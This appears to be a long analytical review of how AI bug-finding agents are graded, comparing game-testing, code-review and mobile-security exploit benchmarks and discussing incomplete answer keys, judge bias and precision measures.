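| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74 | 26 of 48 | 54.2% | 95.9% | 2.7% | 10 |
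| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 21 of 48 | 43.8% | 91.7% | 8.3% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56 | 31 of 48 | 64.6% | 89.3% | 10.7% | 10 |

Astra and Argon each missed 17 planted bugs, so they tie on recall, but Astra made fewer mistakes. Sol and Astra each have one inconclusive report, so their precision and false discovery rate don't add up to 100%.

Maniar and Banatt don't publish key-only precision, but it can be calculated from their table if each planted bug appears in only one trial. In that case, the number of reports that match the key equals the number of planted bugs found, because BugGym merges duplicates within a trial. The next table shows the results, with the models in order of key-only precision.

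| Model | Key-only precision (calculated) | Augmented precision (published) | Accepted reports of unlisted bugs (calculated) | Distinct unlisted bugs (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21/36 = 58.3% | 91.7% | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31/56 = 55.4% | 89.3% | 19 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31/67 = 46.3% | 98.5% | 35 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26/74 = 35.1% | 95.9% | 45 | 10 |

Astra and Sol have the highest augmented precision but the lowest key-only precision. As the earlier algebra implies, the gap between a model's two precisions equals the share of its reports that describe real bugs missing from the key. According to the judge, this share is 61% for Sol, 52% for Astra, and about a third for Luna and Argon. A benchmark that used the same planted bugs but didn't check the other reports would have ranked Luna first, although Luna found the fewest planted bugs and the fewest unlisted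 ones.

Repeated reports account for part of this effect. Astra's 35 accepted reports of unlisted bugs cover only 11 distinct bugs, and Sol's 45 cover only 10. Repetition is expected because the two variants of a quest share a scenario, so an accidental fault can appear in both. A fault in a part of the world that many quests use could appear in many trials.

If BugGym also merged accepted reports of the same bug across trials but left false and inconclusive reports unmerged, augmented precision would be 97.7% for Astra, 92.3% for Sol, 88.9% for Luna and 87.2% for Argon, the same order as before. Key-only precision would be 77.8% for Luna, 72.1% for Astra, 66.7% for Sol and 66.0% for Argon. Luna would still rank first on key-only precision, but Argon would fall from second place to last. So the key-only order depends on how a benchmark treats repeated reports as well as on which bugs its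 key omits.

### A judge from the same family

These comparisons assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. The judge, Sol, assessed its own reports, those of two other OpenAI models and those of one competitor, Argon. Argon filed 56 of the 233 reports but six of the 11 that Sol judged false. Argon may make more mistakes, or Sol may have been stricter with it. If two of those six verdicts were wrong, Argon would overtake Luna on augmented precision, and if four were wrong, it would overtake Sol.

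Language models tend to favour answers from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families choose between pairs of answers. Each judge supported its own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. BugGym's judge assesses one report at a time, which is closer to the setting that Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges decided whether an output met criteria that a program could check. When an output had failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they or a model from their family had written it.

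Such a bias doesn't always change a ranking. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points more than a GPT judge did, on a seven-point scale. The two judges still ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. BugGym's differences in precision are small, so bias could more easily change its ranking.

The judge's access to the source code should help, but the judge may still prefer familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own model family more easily, and that accounting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. The simplest test for BugGym would be to have a model from a third developer judge the same reports.

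### Verdicts without a replay

The judge reads saved evidence and code but never runs the game to see whether a reported failure recurs. Studies of other software suggest that judging without running the software can produce both false positives and false negatives.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models whether hardware designs met their specifications, without letting them run simulations. Together, the models rejected correct designs 325 times out of 1,368 and accepted buggy ones 59 times out of 1,368. Some of the wrong rejections rested on requirements the models had invented. A judge that tends to reject correct designs would confirm too many bug reports.

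*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) found that the opposite error, dismissing real bugs, is also a serious problem. Two systems in which a language model made the final decision dismissed 14 and 18 of 40 confirmed bugs. A system that decided by running the code dismissed none, but let through 22 to 25 more false alarms.

BugGym's judge has better evidence than the models in these studies because it has a record of the run. If the trajectory shows that a door didn't open, a replay adds little. A replay would help more when the cause is unclear, for example when a character fails to appear and the game may only have been slow to load it. Another part of Maniar and Banatt's system already turns a successful playthrough into a script that repeats it without a language model, and one such script completes the whole game in 7.6 minutes. A similar script might be able to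 repeat the steps that led to a reported bug.

### Design opinions and human review

A replay can't settle reports about the game's design, however. The key records what the designers intended for each planted design concern, such as a drop rate of 50%, but the judge has to infer the intention behind an unlisted one. The source code might show that an item drops 5% of the time, but not whether somebody chose that rate or mistyped it. BugGym accepts unplanted design concerns as well as unplanted bugs, and the published results don't show how many of the extras are design concerns. If many are, augmented precision partly measures whether the agent and the judge have the same preferences in game design.

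People who know the game could check the judge's verdicts, but Maniar and Banatt report no comparison with human verdicts. They write that the metrics use "final reviewed findings" and that some reports remained inconclusive after "re-review", but they don't say whether a person or a model did the reviewing.

Other studies describe their checks in more detail. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's decisions, and the judge agreed with them on 48. The researchers then checked every match the judge had accepted in the whole study and found one mistake. Their judge had the easier task of comparing findings with known vulnerabilities. Mahmud, who also used language models to grade explanations of bugs, chose the two main judges from different developers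 and had a person check every explanation the judges labelled as describing a nonexistent defect.

A similar check would take little work for BugGym, since the four models' extras amount to at most 34 distinct bugs. It would still matter, because the models reported many of these bugs repeatedly, so one wrong confirmation can affect several reports. Sol's ten extras account for 45 accepted reports. If the judge had wrongly confirmed just one extra bug that Sol reported four times, Sol's augmented precision would fall from 95.9% to 90.5%, below Luna's.

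### Small numbers and unequal conditions

Recall is also uncertain because there are only 48 planted bugs. The 95% Wilson interval is about 50% to 77% for Astra and Argon, and 31% to 58% for Luna. The models all looked for the same bugs, so a bug-by-bug comparison would be more precise, but the published table gives only totals.

These intervals don't show how much a model's results would vary if it played the same quests again, because BugGym's 96 trials cover each variant only once. On *Bug Hunt Bench*, Huryn ran 36 configurations three times each with identical settings. The median gap between a configuration's best and worst runs was five bugs out of 105. Sonnet 5.5 had the largest gap, fixing 57, 54 and 43 bugs in its three runs. In BugGym, Sol differs from Astra and Argon by only five bugs out of 48.

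The models also played under different conditions. Luna and Sol had 30 minutes per trial and a very high reasoning setting, while Astra and Argon had 45 minutes and a lower one. Recall is calculated over all planted bugs, including those an agent never reached, so the extra time may explain part of Astra's and Argon's lead. Maniar and Banatt write that they wanted to show that such testing is feasible rather than to benchmark the efficiency of models, and their results support feasibility better than they support a ranking.

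## Code review benchmarks: when human comments are the answer key

Before developers merge a change into a program's main code, a colleague usually reads it and comments on possible problems. On GitHub, the author submits the change as a pull request, which includes a diff listing the lines added and removed. Several companies now sell agents that write review comments. These agents mostly read code instead of operating the software, but grading them raises the same problem as grading testing agents.

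The obvious answer key is the comments that human reviewers left on the same pull request. It takes little work to build, because the reviews already exist, and it records problems that somebody cared about. But reviewers mention only what they notice and consider worth raising, so a line without comments may still contain a bug. An agent's comment that matches no human comment may describe a real bug, express a preference or be wrong.

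### Checking the comments that no human made

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, looked at what such unmatched comments contain. They collected 447 human comments that suggested an improvement, from 179 pull requests in open-source Java and Python projects. In 266 of them, the reviewer asked for refactoring rather than a defect fix. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable.

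The researchers gave each commented file and its diff to ChatGPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, and asked it to list any issues. It made the same recommendation as the human in 45 of the 447 cases (10%), or 23% counting partial matches. Of its 1,290 comments, 1,189 matched nothing a human had written.

Two of the researchers independently read 292 of these unmatched comments. They had planned to label a comment meaningful if the issue was in the code and the human review had missed it, and not meaningful otherwise. After 30 comments they had disagreed on nine, so they added labels for generic comments, which gave the developer nothing specific to fix, and for comments they could not judge without knowing the project. They disagreed on about 20% of the whole sample, and the third researcher helped settle 16 cases.

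Of the 292 comments in the sample, 115 were judged meaningful, 68 not meaningful and 86 generic, while 23 were left unjudged. The meaningful share is 39% of the whole sample, or 43% without the unjudged comments. One of the meaningful comments describes a clear bug in Certbot, a tool that manages website certificates. The new code was meant to shorten two long lists of domains, but it stored the shortened second list in the variable for the first. On another project, a reviewer wrongly warned that two new log messages would duplicate each other. The messages were in different branches of a condition, so they could never both appear.

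Counting only comments that match the key, ChatGPT's precision is 101/1,290, or 8%. If the sample was random, the sampling formula given earlier puts precision at 44% (95% interval 39% to 49%) when meaningful unmatched comments are included. This implies that ChatGPT made about 470 meaningful comments that no human made, more than the 447 on the key. However, the bar for labelling a comment meaningful was fairly low. Another comment with that label suggested only that a log warning should include the error details.

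The share of unmatched comments that were meaningful also depended on the prompt. When Crupi and colleagues gave the same model much more of the surrounding code, it made fewer comments, and only 31% of the unmatched ones they could judge were meaningful. Benchmark designers therefore can't use one fixed factor to correct every agent's precision.

### Enlarging the key with models' findings

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to fill the gaps in the answer key before using it for grading. Their benchmark has 200 pull requests from 50 projects in ten programming languages. They began with 391 issues raised by human reviewers, which a language model condensed from the original discussions. Six language models then reviewed the same changes, using a company's internal review system and Claude Code. A program removed duplicates from the models' comments, and 80 software engineers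 checked the rest. At least two engineers judged each comment independently, and a core team of six settled disagreements.

The engineers checked 2,145 model comments. This added 1,114 issues to the key, bringing the total to 1,505, an increase of 285%. The human reviewers had raised only about a quarter of these 1,505 issues.

The models' findings overlapped very little. Of the 1,145 listed issues that at least one model found, 1,027 came from a single model, 107 from two and 11 from three. Together, the models found only 31 of the 391 issues that humans found.

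Capture-recapture would put the total at 1,145 × 391 / 31, or about 14,400 issues, which is 72 per pull request. This is probably far too high, because human reviewers and models seem to notice different things, which makes the overlap smaller than the formula assumes, and some duplicates may not have been merged. Still, only one model reported each of nine in ten of the models' issues, so a seventh model would probably have added many more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a fully comprehensive key is still unattainable.

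A pooled key also favours the systems that contributed to it. Each of the six models added, on average, about 170 issues that no other model found. A new model of equal ability would presumably find a similar number, but these would be missing from the key and would count as errors. The original six can earn credit for finding their own issues again, though they won't find all of them because a model's comments vary from run to run. TREC pooling puts search systems that arrive after the judging at the same disadvantage.

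*AACR-Bench* does not show how much a model gains from helping to build the answer key, because all five models it tested had done so. Claude Code was also both a source of comments and the agent framework under test. In that framework, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest precision, 39.9%, while the other four models reached between 9.9% and 15.3%. Sonnet may be better at this task, or it may have contributed more of the key. Rescoring each model without the comments that only it contributed, as Zobel did with search systems, would help to separate the two explanations.

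Most comments still match no issue in the enlarged key. Without retrieved context, GPT-5.2 found 47% of the listed issues with a precision of 7%. If one comment matched each issue it found, it wrote about 10,000 comments, and about 9,400 of them were counted as errors. Nobody checked how many of those were valid.

A smaller benchmark offers more direct evidence that such keys stay incomplete. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people curated the same 50 pull requests several times, and that each pass turned up real issues the previous one had missed, with no sign of levelling off. The tools' comments contained 41 further concerns that at least three tools had raised independently. Agreement between tools doesn't prove that a concern is valid, but these would be a sensible place to look for missing entries. The key's 136 issues also include six that none of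 the 20 tools found.

### Turning comments into tests

Even two comments on the same line are hard to compare, because people can describe one fault in many ways. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 papers in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* and recommended that benchmarks run code more often instead of relying on text. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, converts each human comment into a test that fails on the submitted code and passes once a developer has dealt with the comment.

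One example comes from a library for writing Telegram bots. The submitted code checks whether a keyboard layout is valid by looking inside its first row. A reviewer pointed out that the code did not first check that the rows were lists, so the malformed layout `[1]` would cause an error. The test passes `[1]` to the function and requires it to return false.

Grading then takes three steps:

1. The review tool reads the pull request and writes its comments.
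2. A separate coding agent, which can't see the tests, revises the code according to those comments.
3. The benchmark runs the tests on the revised code.

If a test now passes, the tool gets credit. In the Telegram example, Codex worded the problem quite differently from the human reviewer, but its comment led to a revision that passed.

Most human comments can't become tests. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues started with 1,313 comments and kept the 595 that raised a specific, checkable issue. They got working tests for 481 of these, then dropped every comment that the coding agent failed to address. The final benchmark has 234 tests from 184 pull requests. The table shows how four review tools performed. Behavioural tests run the code, while structural tests inspect its text, for example to check whether it contains a certain type of field.

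| Tool | Comments | Behavioural tests passed (of 42) | Structural tests passed (of 192) | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Together, the four tools passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. The human reviewers' score of 100% is not a fair comparison, because the last filtering step removed every human comment that would have failed.

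Claude Code's lead over PR-Agent and Codex comes entirely from the structural tests, which make up 82% of the benchmark. These tests can require the same fix the human reviewer proposed. In PostHog, an analytics program, a reviewer objected that a database field could hold only 200 characters and asked for a type without a limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it to match a similar field that allowed 400. It earned no credit because the test checks for the unlimited type. The human's fix is better, but Claude Code had found the problem. The benchmark therefore grades the proposed fix as well as the detection, and a valid fix that the reviewer did not think of could fail.

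Comments about anything else neither gain nor lose credit. To see what this scoring misses, two annotators with access to the full code read all 92 comments the tools made on six randomly chosen pull requests. They judged 77 (84%) useful because they pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement. This supports the researchers' view that pass rates are low more because the tools raise different concerns from human reviewers than because their comments are poor. However, six pull requests are too few for a precise estimate, and the 92 comments may include some that matched a test.

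The figure is twice the share that Crupi and colleagues found meaningful. Newer tools probably explain part of the difference, but the standards also differed. Crupi and colleagues labeled vague comments separately and looked only at comments that no human had made.

### Finding more bugs and raising more noise

An agent can usually find more of the listed issues by commenting more. In *AACR-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 10% of the issues when it ran in Claude Code and 43% when it reviewed each part of the diff directly, but its precision fell from 40% to 9%. As in Song's study, the answer key alone can't show whether the extra comments were wrong or described real issues missing from the key.

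In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) also grade the comments that don't match the answer key. Their key comes from bugs that developers reported and fixed later. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, so the bugs had got past any original review. The checked part of the benchmark has 174 pull requests with one known bug each. A language model labels every comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. The usefulness rate is the share of comments in the first two groups. It resembles augmented precision but is more generous, because valid suggestions can be about style.

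The first version of the study, from March 2026, compared agents that reviewed a change once with agents that used Reflexion, a method in which the model rereads its own review and looks for bugs it missed. The table shows the results, with approximate comment counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Known bugs found | All comments | Noise | Key-only precision | Usefulness rate |
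|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 47 of 174 | 1,320 | 220 | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 57 of 174 | 1,120 | 380 | 5.1% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 32 of 174 | 910 | 230 | 3.5% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 48 of 174 | 1,500 | 790 | 3.2% | 47.7% |

Reflexion helped GPT-5.2 find ten more bugs, but it also produced about 160 more spurious comments. With Reflexion, GPT-5-mini found 16 more bugs and made over 500 more spurious comments. Key-only precision obscures this increase in spurious comments. GPT-5.2 with Reflexion ranks first on that measure but third on usefulness.

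The trade-off did not appear in the revised study, *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026), in which Pereira, Sinha and colleagues tested four models and had three language models judge every comment. Reflexion raised both the share of known bugs found and the usefulness rate for all four models. The best agents, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with Reflexion, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the known bugs. The later result deserves more weight because it rests on more models and judges. But it doesn't show that a second look alone makes reviews more useful, because the Reflexion agent's opening prompt also includes an instruction to report only issues it is confident about, which the one-pass agent does not receive.

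Some systems find few bugs even though most of their comments are useful. Google's Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the known bugs, so a team that looked only at usefulness would overrate it.

The usefulness rate should be read with caution. The main judging prompt in the November study gives the judge the comment, a description of the known bug and the names of the files in the fix, but not the code. The judge can therefore recognise a comment that matches the known bug, but it can't check whether any other comment is true. The prompt also tells the judge to choose "noise" only for comments it finds really annoying or unhelpful, so a confident comment about a bug that doesn't exist could easily pass as a valid suggestion.

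Three developers labelled 60 comments as a check. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the developers' majority on 71.7% of them. Agreement between pairs of developers was only 0.48 to 0.75, so some of the disagreement comes from the task. The three judges gave different absolute scores but mostly agreed on which agent was better, so Pereira and colleagues advise comparing agents only when the same judge scores them.

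### Credit for findings outside the reference set

ReviewBench, from the software company LangChain, gives partial credit for findings outside its answer key. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes 59 tasks with 64 "baseline" issues, which the company selected from trusted reviewers' comments on its own code. Coverage is the share of baseline issues that the agent finds, and precision is the share of its findings that a language-model judge considers correct. A finding outside the baseline counts towards precision if the code supports it, but not towards coverage, and it earns no separate bonus. The headline score is F1.

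Suppose that a set of tasks has ten baseline issues and an agent submits ten findings. Three match the baseline, five are correct but unlisted, and two are wrong. Under the ReviewBench rule, the agent's precision is 80%, its coverage 30% and its F1 about 44%. Without the five unlisted findings, its precision would be 60% and its F1 40%, so reporting them raises its F1 slightly. Under closed-set grading, reporting them would lower its F1 from 40% to 30%. The ReviewBench rule removes the reason to withhold unlisted bugs, provided that the judge can tell correct findings from wrong ones.

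The strongest runs recovered about 30% of the baseline issues, although the agents' findings were generally valid. Hollon used the same simple setup for every model, but the company was building its own review agent at the time, and outsiders can't easily check the results because the code is private.

Other benchmarks neither penalise nor reward unlisted findings. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a judge labels each comment as confirmed, plausible or fabricated. A plausible comment is a correct observation that no human reviewer made, and it doesn't count as a hallucination. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) doesn't report precision, on the grounds that treating unmatched comments as false would be misleading.

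Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues use developers' actions as another reference. Besides their fixed set of 50 pull requests, they follow public GitHub projects and count a tool's suggestion as useful if the developer then makes the suggested change. A valid suggestion that the developer ignores still counts as wrong. The two methods ranked 11 tools similarly on precision, with a correlation of 0.69. Their F1 rankings were unrelated (−0.05), so the choice of reference can determine which tool comes first on F1.

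### Companies that test their own products

Makers of review tools also publish benchmarks, and their own products tend to win. According to *AI code review benchmarks*, an overview by the toolmaker Qodo, its competitor Greptile built a set of 50 pull requests with one known bug each, in which unrelated false alarms don't affect the score. Another competitor, Augment, added more issues to the answer key by manual review, and its product came first. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* points out that Greptile and Augment used the same code with different scoring rules and got completely different rankings. Qodo planted defects in 100 pull requests for its own benchmark and also came first, with an F1 of 60.1%.

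These rankings are weak evidence about which tool is best, even if nobody cheated. Whoever enlarges a key decides which extra findings count as real, and a company's view of which findings matter is likely to match what its own product reports. DeepSource has a commercial interest in the subject too. *CodeReviewBench* is more independent but not fully separate from the companies it ranks, since its fixed key builds on data from Greptile and Augment. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues revised the data before using it, and they disclose that each company employs one of them.

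## MobileCybench: executable checks of security properties

Code review benchmarks that turn reviewers' comments into tests can only test for problems a reviewer has already raised. *BountyBench* (2025), by security researchers at Stanford University, has a similar limit. It covers 40 known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) in 25 open-source systems. Bug bounty programs, which reward people for reporting or fixing such flaws, had paid between $10 and $30,485 for each.

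In BountyBench's Detect task, the agent gets a system's code and a running copy, but no description of any flaw. It must submit an exploit, a program that demonstrates a flaw. The evaluator runs the exploit on the current version of the system and on patched versions with a known flaw fixed. If the exploit works on the current version but fails on a patched one, it must have relied on the flaw that the patch removed, and the agent gets credit. Zhang, Ji and colleagues give an example from Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where one user could delete another user's project. The successful exploit worked on the current version but failed once a patch added an ownership check.

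This test works for any type of flaw and identifies which one the agent found, but it needs a patch for that flaw. An exploit of an unlisted flaw works equally well on every version, so the evaluator can't tell it from a program that demonstrates nothing. An exploit earns credit without a patch only if it makes the system fail its general health checks, for example by taking down the server. The researchers also reviewed the agents' runs by hand, but they acknowledge that the benchmark covers only vulnerabilities they have already added. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running the 2025 model o3, succeeded on five of the 40 tasks with up to three attempts at each. That score approximates key recall and doesn't show whether the agent also found real flaws that nobody had listed.

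### From known flaws to security properties

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, grades exploits against a list of security properties instead of a list of flaws. A security property is a condition that must hold even when an attacker with certain privileges tries to break it. Many flaws can let an attacker break the same property. For each property, the researchers wrote a probe, a program that runs after an exploit and "triggers" if the property no longer holds.

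MobileCybench's main example is Home Assistant, a system for controlling devices in the home. Its Android app reports the phone's location to the owner's server, which can unlock the front door when the phone arrives. One security property is therefore that only the app may report the phone's location. After an exploit has run, the probe reads the recorded location from the server and triggers if it has changed, however the change came about. In one of the benchmark's runs, GPT-5.5 found a previously unreported flaw that let another app on the phone set the location, and the probe triggered. The flaw is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Home Assistant has fixed it.

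The difference between the two benchmarks can be written compactly. Let $x$ be an exploit, $B$ the current version of the software and $B_v$ a version without the flaw $v$. Let $s_0$ be the state of the system before the exploit runs and $s_x$ its state afterwards. With an answer key $K$ of known flaws and a list $P$ of properties, an exploit earns credit if

$$\text{BountyBench:}\quad x \text{ works on } B \text{ but not on } B_v, \text{ for some } v \in K$$

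$$\text{MobileCybench:}\quad p \text{ holds in } s_0 \text{ but not in } s_x, \text{ for some } p \in P$$

The first condition leaves out BountyBench's health checks. Probes resemble GUITestScape's written correctness criteria, but a program applies them, so the verdict doesn't depend on how a language model reads a screenshot.

Writing a probe still requires knowing what the app's designers intended. Home Assistant deliberately let other apps request a location update, which is useful for automation tools. A probe that forbade all contact from other apps would have flagged this feature as a flaw. The correct, narrower property is that other apps may request an update but may not supply the location. Zhang, Huang and colleagues derived such properties from each app's source code and documentation and from pilot runs of agents. They then wrote the probes with help from AI coding tools, which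 took about 30 hours of their own time per app.

### How the benchmark scores an exploit

MobileCybench tests 13 open-source Android apps, which range from over 10,000 to over 10 million downloads, in two settings. In the malicious-app setting, the attacker has an app on the victim's phone. In the remote-attacker setting, the attacker has only an ordinary account on the same server as the victim. Of the 495 probes, 414 check properties specific to one app, with 227 in the malicious-app setting and 187 in the remote-attacker setting. The other 81 are generic probes, which run only in the malicious-app setting and check for behavior that would be wrong in any app, such as a crash or the leak of a planted secret.

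Scoring takes four steps:

1. **Submission.** The agent studies the app for up to two hours and submits one exploit. In half of the runs it has the app's source code, and in the other half only the packaged app, with its code obfuscated.
2. **Replay.** The evaluator sets up a fresh emulated phone and a fresh server, and fills them with a fixed set of accounts, files, messages and settings. It then runs the exploit without the agent.
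3. **Probes.** The probes inspect the phone, the server and the database. The exploit's own claim of success has no effect on the score. The run counts as triggered if at least one probe triggers.
4. **Attribution.** To find out which flaw a successful exploit used, the evaluator replays it on a build that contains a known flaw and on a patched build. If the effect disappears on the patched build, the exploit relied on that flaw.

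The table shows the result of the last step for the Home Assistant exploit. Both columns use the same exploit and probes, so the difference must come from the patch.

| Type of property | Build with the flaw | Patched build |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Triggered | Not triggered |
| Integrity (the recorded location is unchanged) | Triggered | Not triggered |
| Confidentiality | Not triggered | Not triggered |
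| Availability | Not triggered | Not triggered |

A single flaw triggered two probes, so counting triggered probes would overstate the number of flaws. The count could also be too low, since exploits of two different flaws can trigger the same probe. Attribution solves both problems by grouping exploits by the flaw they depend on. This deduplicates more soundly than comparing the wording of reports, but it requires a working patch for every flaw.

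BountyBench and MobileCybench both compare patched and unpatched builds. BountyBench usually uses the comparison to decide whether the agent gets credit, while MobileCybench makes it after scoring, so an agent keeps its credit even if nobody has yet written a patch for what it found. When the researchers later add a flaw to their collection, they can check old exploits against it without rerunning the agents.

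### What the five agents found

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 in the open-source coding tool OpenCode, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in Claude Code. One app, Termux, has no server and so no remote-attacker task, which leaves 25 combinations of app and setting. Each combination was tested with and without source code, giving 50 configurations per agent. Each agent attempted every configuration twice, for 500 runs. In the published trigger rate, a configuration counts as triggered if either attempt succeeded.

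| Model | Triggered runs (of 100) | Triggered configurations (of 50) | Distinct flaws | Runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 | 19 | 14 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 18 | 13 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 16 | 10 | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 0% |

The ranking of the top four agents is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 by one configuration but trails it by one run. After correcting for comparisons between ten pairs of agents, only the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 remains statistically significant. The overall rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 13 apps. Without source code, agents triggered 28.8% of configurations, with a 95% interval of 14% to 46% when the researchers resampled whole apps.

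All 124 runs that triggered a probe triggered an app-specific one, and no run triggered a generic probe. Of those 124 runs, 80 were in the malicious-app setting, where grading based only on crashes and other universal failures would therefore have given all five agents zero. Such failures aren't necessarily rare in these apps. The instructions asked for one high-severity flaw, so an agent that noticed a crash had good reason to submit something more serious.

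The researchers attributed 120 of the 124 triggered runs to 19 distinct known flaws. Three easy flaws, two in the article-saving app wallabag and one in the audiobook app Audiobookshelf, account for 57 of the triggered runs. In wallabag, 39 of 40 runs succeeded.

Because of such easy targets, the trigger rate hides differences in how many flaws the agents find. Access to the source code raised it only from 28.8% to 32.8%, but the number of distinct flaws rose from 12 to 17. Once an agent has triggered a probe in a configuration, finding a different flaw there can't raise the rate further. (The runs with source code also had unrestricted internet access, so the code may not explain the whole increase.)

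The attributions provide another test of capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. GPT-5.5 found 13 flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol found 14, with 10 in common, so the formula gives $13 \times 14 / 10 \approx 18$. The estimate is already too low, because the five agents together found 19. An underestimate is likely when both models come from the same developer.

### How many of the flaws were new

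Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 vulnerabilities that were not in the public record. Zhang, Huang and colleagues reported all of them to the apps' maintainers, who have validated 12, patching seven and acknowledging five. The other 11 have not yet been validated. The researchers are withholding details of the vulnerabilities that are not yet public. Six of the 23 now have entries in the public catalogue.

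Some of the 23 flaws came up while the researchers were building the benchmark, so that total is not a score for the agents. For attribution, the researchers use these 23 flaws and one older flaw in the file-sharing app ownCloud. In the scored runs, the agents' exploits reached 19 of the 24 flaws, and 18 of those 19 were previously unreported.

A conventional answer key, made up of published vulnerabilities, would have missed most of the agents' 124 successful runs. The researchers attributed 118 of the runs to flaws that were not public before the project and only two to the ownCloud flaw, which had been public since 2023. The key would have covered those two runs, or at most six if all four unattributed runs had also used published flaws.

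The published results don't show how many of the 18 flaws were unknown to the researchers when they wrote the probes that caught them. The researchers fixed the list of properties before the scored runs, but they had drawn partly on pilot runs of agents. If a pilot agent broke a property, they could add a probe for it, and a similar agent would be likely to trigger that probe later. For a handful of apps, they also chose an older release, typically because it still contained flaws on which they had based probes or patches. A list of when each probe was written and each flaw was discovered would show which came first.

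A trigger doesn't show that the agent discovered anything, either. In four triggered runs, all on ownCloud, the agent looked up the public advisory for the 2023 flaw. Zhang, Huang and colleagues count a working exploit of that flaw as success at exploitation, but not as a discovery. A probe triggers whether the agent discovered the flaw or looked it up, so a claim of novelty needs a separate check of what was public and when.

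### Can the triggers be trusted?

Several checks suggest that few of the triggers are false. When the researchers replayed an exploit that does nothing, no probe triggered in any of the 25 combinations of app and setting. They ran each combination only once, though, so they could have missed a probe that occasionally triggers by chance. Attribution gives stronger evidence, because in 120 of the 124 triggered runs, a patch for one specific defect removed the effect. This would be unlikely if the probes were reacting to random disturbances. In one of the other four runs, the exploit reached the same result through two separate defects, so no single patch could stop it.

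After seeing results from scored runs, the researchers edited five of the 34 app-specific probes that had triggered, which could have biased the scores. They report that no edit made a probe more permissive and that they rescored every saved exploit affected by an edit. One run lost its trigger, and another regained one after a technical fault was repaired, so the total stayed the same.

None of these checks proves that a property is the right one. A patch can show that an exploit depends on a certain line of code, but not that the developers consider the behaviour a security problem. The best evidence that they do is the maintainers' validation of 12 flaws.

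### What a run without a trigger means

In 317 runs, the agent submitted an exploit that ran to the end without triggering a probe. Some of these exploits surely did nothing of interest. Others may have broken a property that nobody had thought to check, but they also score zero. Of the 441 exploits that ran, 124 (28%) earned credit. If the triggers are correct, this is a lower limit on augmented precision.

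The researchers' reference exploits, one for each of the 24 flaws, give some idea of how much the probes miss. Nineteen of them trigger an app-specific probe. (The agents also found 19 flaws, but this is a coincidence.) One of the five misses takes effect only when a real victim opens something, which an automatic replay can't imitate. The other four have a real effect, but in a place that no probe checks or where the benchmark has no starting data to compare.

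If the probes missed the same proportion of the agents' working exploits, then about $124 \times 5/19 \approx 33$ of the 317 would have demonstrated real flaws, and augmented precision would be about 36%. The true number could well be higher, because the same people wrote the probes and collected the flaws, so the probes probably cover those flaws better than flaws found by others. To estimate the share of the 317 exploits that are real, security experts could use the sampling method described earlier and examine 50 of them chosen at random.

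Unlike a conventional benchmark, MobileCybench can correct such a gap with little work. Once somebody writes the missing probe, the evaluator can replay the saved exploits against it and credit agents for flaws they found months earlier. But the probes also need upkeep, because a new feature can change what an app should allow. Zhang, Huang and colleagues suggest that maintainers could keep probes for their own software and run incoming exploits against them, to sort reports by what the exploits demonstrate rather than what the reporters claim.

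### One exploit per run, and refusals

Each run allows one submission, so an agent that finds five flaws has to pick one and scores the same as an agent that finds only that one. This rule removes any reward for filing many reports, but the benchmark therefore can't measure how many false reports an agent would send to a maintainer without this limit.

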